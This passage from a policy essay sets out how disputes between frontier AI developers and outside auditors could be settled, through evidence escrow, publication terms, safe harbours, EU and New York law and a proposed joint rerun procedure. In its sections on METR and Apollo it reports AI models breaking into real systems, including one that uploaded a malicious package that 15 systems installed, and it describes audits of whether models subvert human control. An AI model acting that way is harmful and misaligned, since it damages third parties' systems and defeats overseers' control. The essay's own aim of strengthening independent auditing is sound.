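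Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. A less drastic step would be to publish a hash of each unredacted document alongside its public version. Once the secrets were out of date, Anthropic could release the originals, and readers could confirm that METR had reviewed the same text.

### Keeping an old model usable

An old model's weights are easier to store than to run. A model with a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving software that works on them. In five years that software may not run on the available chips, and a replacement could split up sums or handle the system prompt differently, which could change the model's outputs.

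The holder should therefore archive the whole software environment and test it at the time of the deposit. It can store the model's answers to a few hundred questions, along with the probabilities the model gave to each token. Anyone who later revives the model can repeat those questions before running the disputed test. If the probabilities match within a tolerance set in advance, the revived system is probably close enough to the original for that test. If they don't match, a test that finds no problem is only weak evidence against the auditor's finding. The holder should also archive and test an agent's tools and simulated computers.

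### Theft, dangerous files and a dependent holder

An escrow creates another place from which evidence can be stolen. In August 2026, METR reported that it had had two security incidents that year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR. The weights of an unreleased model would be far more valuable than such a key, and few nonprofits could protect them as well as a large developer can.

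One safeguard is to encrypt the deposit and split the key, so that no single party can open it. Suppose the key is the number 512. The two sides pick a random slope, say 30, and draw the line *y* = 512 + 30*x*. The developer gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 542, the auditor gets 572 at *x* = 2, and the holder gets 602 at *x* = 3. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 512 at *x* = 0. One point alone fits a line to any key. (Real systems use a version of this with remainders and much larger numbers.)

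If the auditor and the escrow holder can open the deposit together, the developer can't block them, but they could also open it without good reason. A developer may therefore insist that all three take part, which gives each of them a veto. Keeping the encrypted weights in the developer's data centre lowers the risk of theft, but the developer could then lose them.

Some deposits would be dangerous even if the holder is honest. A model without its filters may give instructions for making a weapon, and the transcripts of a successful test may contain those instructions. The holder needs a few people whom both sides trust to read such material, as AISI and Anthropic arranged for the July transcripts. It may also have to publish only counts.

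The holder also has to be independent of both sides. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and the same rule makes sense for whoever keeps the evidence. A holder that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to find that a deposit is complete or that a trigger hasn't been met, and a holder that depends on grants from the auditor's supporters has a reason to find the opposite. It would help if both sides paid equal fees in advance, but many auditors could not afford half the cost of keeping a frontier model ready to run. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, as long as none could withdraw its money because of a result.

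## Who settles a dispute: contracts, rights of reply and law

Even when both sides have kept their evidence, someone has to rerun the test and decide what the result means. For most serious findings about the most capable models, there is no public sign that this happens.

### Findings without a public response

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for companies' responses to outside findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 findings. In 211 of them, a test of an identifiable developer's models revealed a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company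 to 154 of those (86%).

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. This excludes quiet fixes, as well as correct rebuttals published by developers that reran the test and found the auditor's mistake. The 86% therefore reflects how rarely the public can trace a finding to a fix. It doesn't measure how many findings companies ignored or how many were wrong.

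Silence is neither a rebuttal nor an admission. The developer may have confirmed the finding and fixed the fault, or confirmed it and done nothing. It may have failed to reproduce the finding and seen no need to say so, or never have run the test at all. What a reader can infer depends on whether developers are more often silent about true findings or about false ones:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

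Suppose a reader thinks a finding is 70% likely to be right, and developers stay silent about 80% of true findings and 95% of false ones. Silence should then lower the reader's estimate to 66%. If developers stayed silent about true findings more often than false ones, silence should raise it. The study measured neither rate, so silence should hardly change the reader's estimate.

Governments seldom stepped in either. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had been used in policy in some way, but they found binding action in only one case.

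### Who controls publication

An auditor with inside access may learn the answer but be unable to publish it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people as saying that both companies sought significant control over publication in their negotiations with evaluators.

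The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since evaluators can't forget what they learn about how a company trains its models. But a third person told Reuters that what companies consider secret can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. If a developer removes that information, readers may not see the evidence behind a conclusion.

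*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies qualified this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. The sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

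The terms evaluators have since described are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition about conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a safety test failed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether its own employee's testimony counts in a possible dispute with Apollo. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

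Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not know about those findings and could not dispute them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disagreements about access and redactions that OpenAI's staff and executives have not resolved. It can overrule managers who want to hide something embarrassing, but it is part of the organization being assessed, so it is closer to an internal appeals body than a neutral referee.

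### Terms of service and safe harbours

Auditors without a contract depend on the terms every customer accepts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that expressly restricted benchmarking or banned certain competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to ban customers from using a model's output to build a rival product, but a university that both tests models and trains its own may not know whether an audit would break such a ban.

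The count does not measure how often developers enforce these terms. Even an unenforced clause can affect a dispute, because the developer could close the auditor's account after publication and so prevent the auditor from rerunning the test. A third team checking the result would have to accept the same terms.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest. In such schemes, the developer typically promises not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. In return, testers must stay within limits, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Intent can be hard to judge, since a researcher and a criminal may send the same request for attack code. A developer could ask testers to register, but it would then know which queries were theirs and could give them special treatment.

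The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains a safe harbour of this kind. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. They may ask evaluators to delay publication, but normally for no more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

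OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before findings are published. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that it released in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay protects users when a flaw is dangerous, but an auditor should agree to it only if the developer keeps the old version of the model for later checks.

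### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension requires both sides' consent.

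Anthropic has contradicted its first account of the incidents, so METR will have a specific disagreement to examine. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone. Outsiders can judge its revised account because Anthropic has published the transcript of the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed.

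Anthropic's replications also show how much an investigator must specify before repeating a test. In a simulated exercise modelled on that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's 100 scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver harmful code in 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the permitted scope, and the two organizations counted different actions. Either organization could therefore report that it had failed to reproduce the other's rate, even if both rates were correct.

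### Apollo's complaint about OpenAI

At the start of December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

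Both sides can cite the public announcements in their favour. OpenAI had promised only "selected" models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records for the first stage. But Apollo was to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests did not elicit such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Access to part of one model's training could provide evidence about the first claim for that model, but hardly any about internal use.

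Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might widen the access later, while Meinke described the full scope as OpenAI interpreted it. Neither side has published the contract, which might show who is right. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was not enough to assess the claims.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Because Apollo was free to describe the limits of its work, the public could at least learn of the disagreement. But publicity is a weak remedy for an auditor that needs the developer's cooperation for the rest of a four-month project.

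Access to employees can be just as contentious. NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet.

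### What the law provides

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, sets out what a company must do when it disagrees with an audit. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, so it covers AI mainly where these services use it, for example to rank posts. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative steps it has taken. It must publish both the audit and its reply, apart from confidential passages.

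This gives the public two accounts but no decision about which is correct. The European Commission can open its own investigation, demand data and explanations of algorithms, and impose fines, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. In July 2024 the Commission told the social network X that, in its preliminary view, X was breaking the law, partly by obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to fight the findings in court. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost 17 months later, which is longer than many AI models stay in service. The case came from the Commission's own investigation rather than an annual audit, but a rejected audit finding could follow the same route.

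X's terms of service also banned researchers from collecting public data automatically, and the Commission counted this against the company. The Digital Services Act does not give the same protection to someone who audits a language model through its API.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing for a rerun, because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can demand access through the API or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer for refusing access, but the developer has a right to be heard first. An auditor cannot order any of this, but can send its evidence to the Commission's AI Office or to the scientific panel that advises it.

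The article does not require the developer to keep old versions running, so the Commission might receive the current model when the dispute is about an earlier one. The Act also does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is open to argument whether it applies to purely internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, often long before release.

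New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly bias audits of hiring tools mentioned earlier, is much narrower. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no pass mark and has no procedure for challenging the auditor's figures. The city's consumer agency can penalize an employer for having no audit, but it does not repeat the audit to check its accuracy. Even the simpler check of whether employers comply has produced conflicting results. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

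The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this claim plausible. In practice, contracts like Apollo's therefore determine what the auditors can check.

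| Rule | Who can order a rerun | On which version | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, through its powers to investigate | Normally the live service | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, which may appoint experts | A model on the EU market, with no duty to keep old versions running | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
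| Local Law 144 | Nobody | The tool audited within the past year | The city can penalize a missing audit, but nobody rules on a disputed figure |
| White House accord | Nobody has a legal power | Whichever the contract covers | The company and its auditor, under their contract |

None of these rules lets an auditor and a developer bring a disputed finding to a neutral tester and get an answer within weeks. The two sides would have to agree on that themselves, as Upstart and its critics did when they accepted an independent monitor.

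### A joint rerun, step by step

The procedure below combines the elements that earlier disputes lacked. The auditor and developer could write it into their contract before the audit, or adopt it when a disagreement begins.

1. **Notice.** The auditor sends the developer its finding and log, and sets a publication date no more than 30 business days away.
2. **Freeze.** Within one working day, the developer copies the tested version with its system prompt, filters and settings, and publishes a hash. It can fix the live service immediately. If the tested version no longer exists, the developer says so and lists what has changed.
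3. **Agreed test.** Both sides write down the questions, settings, number of runs, grading rules and margin, and what each possible result will mean. If they have not agreed within a week, the referee chooses.
4. **Two independent runs.** Each side sends the questions to the frozen copy with its own software. Neither sees the other's results until both have given the referee a hash of their logs.
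5. **Referee.** Someone whom both sides accepted beforehand checks the logs, applies the agreed rule, and can order one more run to find the cause of a discrepancy.
6. **Publication.** Both accounts and the referee's decision appear on the same day. If one side refused to take part, the other publishes with a statement from the referee to that effect.

In the painkiller example, the auditor found dangerous doses in 6 of 200 answers, or 3%. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the equivalence test formula given earlier requires about 1,250 answers from each side. Each side therefore puts the auditor's 200 questions to the frozen copy seven times, for 1,400 answers. Suppose the auditor gets 39 dangerous answers (2.8%) and the developer gets 35 (2.5%). The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points, which is inside the margin, so the two runs agree and the developer has reproduced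 the finding. The combined rate for these questions is 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 3.3%.

If both sides had found one or two dangerous answers in 1,400, the developer would have been right that the finding did not reproduce. If the auditor had found 39 and the developer none, chance could not explain the gap, and the referee would compare the complete inputs.

The procedure can't test a model version that nobody kept. If the claim is that something happened once, the referee has to authenticate the transcript instead. Someone with medical knowledge should also read the answers marked as dangerous, in case both sides used the same faulty grading rule.

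### Delay, cost and capture

A six-week procedure could leave the public exposed to a dangerous fault, or let a developer postpone bad publicity until attention has moved on. The freeze partly solves this, because the developer can fix the live service without destroying the evidence. The auditor should also be free to warn users early if the danger is urgent. Six weeks is tolerable for ordinary findings, but it is still a significant delay. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so the rerun would take up more than a third of the time between releases.

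At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, generating 2,800 answers of up to 500 tokens would cost at most $35. The larger costs are the referee's time, the expert graders and the machines that keep the frozen copy available, and a test of agents could cost far more. Developers may also worry about receiving many weak complaints. The Belfer Center's 179 significant findings over 42 months amount to about four a month across the industry, which seems manageable if the procedure is open only to serious findings with a complete log. But the promise of a rerun would probably attract more reports.

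Security is a better reason for a developer to hesitate. Gomez and colleagues point out that access to technical information makes an audit more informative but increases the risk of leaks. They discuss tiered access, time limits and "clean rooms", where auditors examine material in a controlled environment. A developer's internal auditors, who report to its board, could also certify that the frozen copy matches the tested version. That would expose fewer secrets, but the check would be less independent.

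The hardest objection to answer is that the referee, like an escrow holder, can be captured by coming to depend on one of the parties. Developers will be involved in many disputes, while a small auditor may appear only once, so a referee that hopes for more work has a reason to please developers. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, although Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, turned down the company's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that Mowshowitz cites.

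The two sides could pay the referee from a common fund, as suggested for an escrow, and choose the referee at random from a list that both had approved before any dispute. The list could still be too short, because few people can run a frontier model and judge the result, and many of them have worked for a developer or for an auditor that hopes developers will invite it back.
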